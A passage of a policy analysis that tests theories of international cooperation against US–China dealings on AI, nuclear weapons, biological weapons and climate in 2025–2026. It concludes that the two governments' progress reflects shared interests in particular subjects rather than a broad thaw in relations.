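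These decisions all came before Trump and Xi agreed to the AI dialogue, so they are not evidence of its effects, but they show how far biological cooperation would have to recover. The dialogue's stated aim of keeping advanced models away from terrorists gives officials a reason to involve biologists, but the officials would first have to hold a working session.

Biological weapons diplomacy is also in poor condition. Albertson warns that the agreements on biological and chemical weapons could be the next to disappear. Trump's proposal to use AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention did not come out of the dialogue with China.

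### Climate

The two governments' joint Sunnylands climate statement of November 2023 was more detailed than anything they have yet agreed on AI. They supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, promised to include all greenhouse gases in their 2035 targets, and started a working group. They also co-hosted meetings on methane at the next two UN climate conferences.

This cooperation stopped when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day he ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement, under which governments set and report their own climate targets. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and that month he announced that the United States would also leave the climate convention on which the agreement rests. He sent no senior officials to the 2025 climate conference in Brazil. In September 2025 he told the UN that climate change was "the greatest con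 job ever perpetrated on the world". The next day Xi announced that China would cut its emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035.

The three presidents met in Shenzhen during the two weeks scheduled for the 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. Their declaration doesn't mention climate change, and its only promise directly relevant to emissions is to produce more refined petroleum. That promise was mainly a response to shortages caused by the war with Iran, according to the article in Eurasia Review. Diesel prices had reached record highs in September. But the promise shows that the presidents were willing to cooperate on energy in a way that could raise emissions.

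### The predictions beside the record

The table compares each view's prediction with events up to the end of November 2026.

| View | What it predicted | What happened | Does this separate it from rival views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | AI officials meet a problem and bring in biologists or nuclear specialists | No reported case | No: the joint work that would create the problem has barely begun |
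| Issue linkage | An explicit trade, such as chips for launch notices | Washington tightened chip controls and announced no nuclear trade | No: a secret trade is possible, and there may simply have been no offer |
| Trust as an estimate of motives | Change follows costly acts | Few costly acts and little change | No: realists expected the same |
| Trust as a bond | Movement on whatever the two presidents control | A nuclear pledge and an understanding on military AI, but nothing on climate | Slightly: decisions came from the top, though shared interests could explain that |
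| Regime interaction | Rules, wording or methods pass between fields | The principle of human control spread from nuclear weapons to AI | Partly: the mechanism works, but in the opposite direction from the one hoped for |
| Epistemic communities | Experts carry ideas between fields | Sisson and Jiang applied nuclear ideas to AI | No: neither government has adopted their proposals because of them, as far as anyone knows |
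| Compartmentalization | AI contacts survive other quarrels but help little elsewhere | They survived the missile dispute and the new chip rule | Partly: a crisis over Taiwan would be a better test |
| Realism | Talks increase while arsenals and policies stay the same | A pledge without limits, and a growing Chinese arsenal | Partly: it fits best so far, but every other view allows for slow results |

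The short period favors realism, which predicts no change, because six months is too little time to build trust or find out that a testing protocol needs biologists.

### Better relations in general, or one subject at a time

The simplest explanation for nuclear and AI diplomacy reviving in the same year is that Trump wanted better relations with Xi. It accounts for why both produced results at summits and why military contacts increased that autumn. It is also consistent with events involving Russia, with which the United States has no comparable AI dialogue. Trump included Putin in the same nuclear pledge, and American and Russian negotiators were discussing new arms control talks in February. If AI talks had been important to the nuclear pledge, China should have offered more than Russia, but Russia offered more at Shenzhen. Portal Obronny reports that Putin proposed keeping to the old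 New START limits during negotiations, and that Trump refused.

Spillover, by comparison, has no known examples. Nobody has described an AI official who needed help from a nuclear specialist, or a nuclear official who used something from the AI talks.

But a general wish for better relations cannot explain why the two governments revived their AI talks and not their climate cooperation. If the presidents had wanted progress on everything, climate would have been one of the easiest places to start. The governments had a recent joint statement and a working group to revive, while on AI they had held one disappointing meeting. Xi was in power throughout, so the obvious difference is that Biden wanted climate cooperation and Trump does not.

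Trump and Xi's progress, which is mostly verbal, therefore reflects their shared interest in particular subjects rather than a wider thaw in relations. Trump had wanted nuclear talks for years, and by 2026 his administration was worried about criminals and terrorists using advanced AI models. He could have pursued talks on both subjects even if neither had any effect on the other.

Climate is a poor test of spillover because its technical connection to AI testing is so weak that the theory predicts little effect there. The collapse of climate diplomacy is stronger evidence against the hope that goodwill between leaders will spread to every shared danger. Biology is a better test because it is closely connected to AI safety and Trump has shown little interest in working with China on disease. If the two governments agreed on rules for DNA suppliers because their AI officials had found that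 model testing was not enough, his general wish for good relations would be a much less convincing explanation for the agreement.
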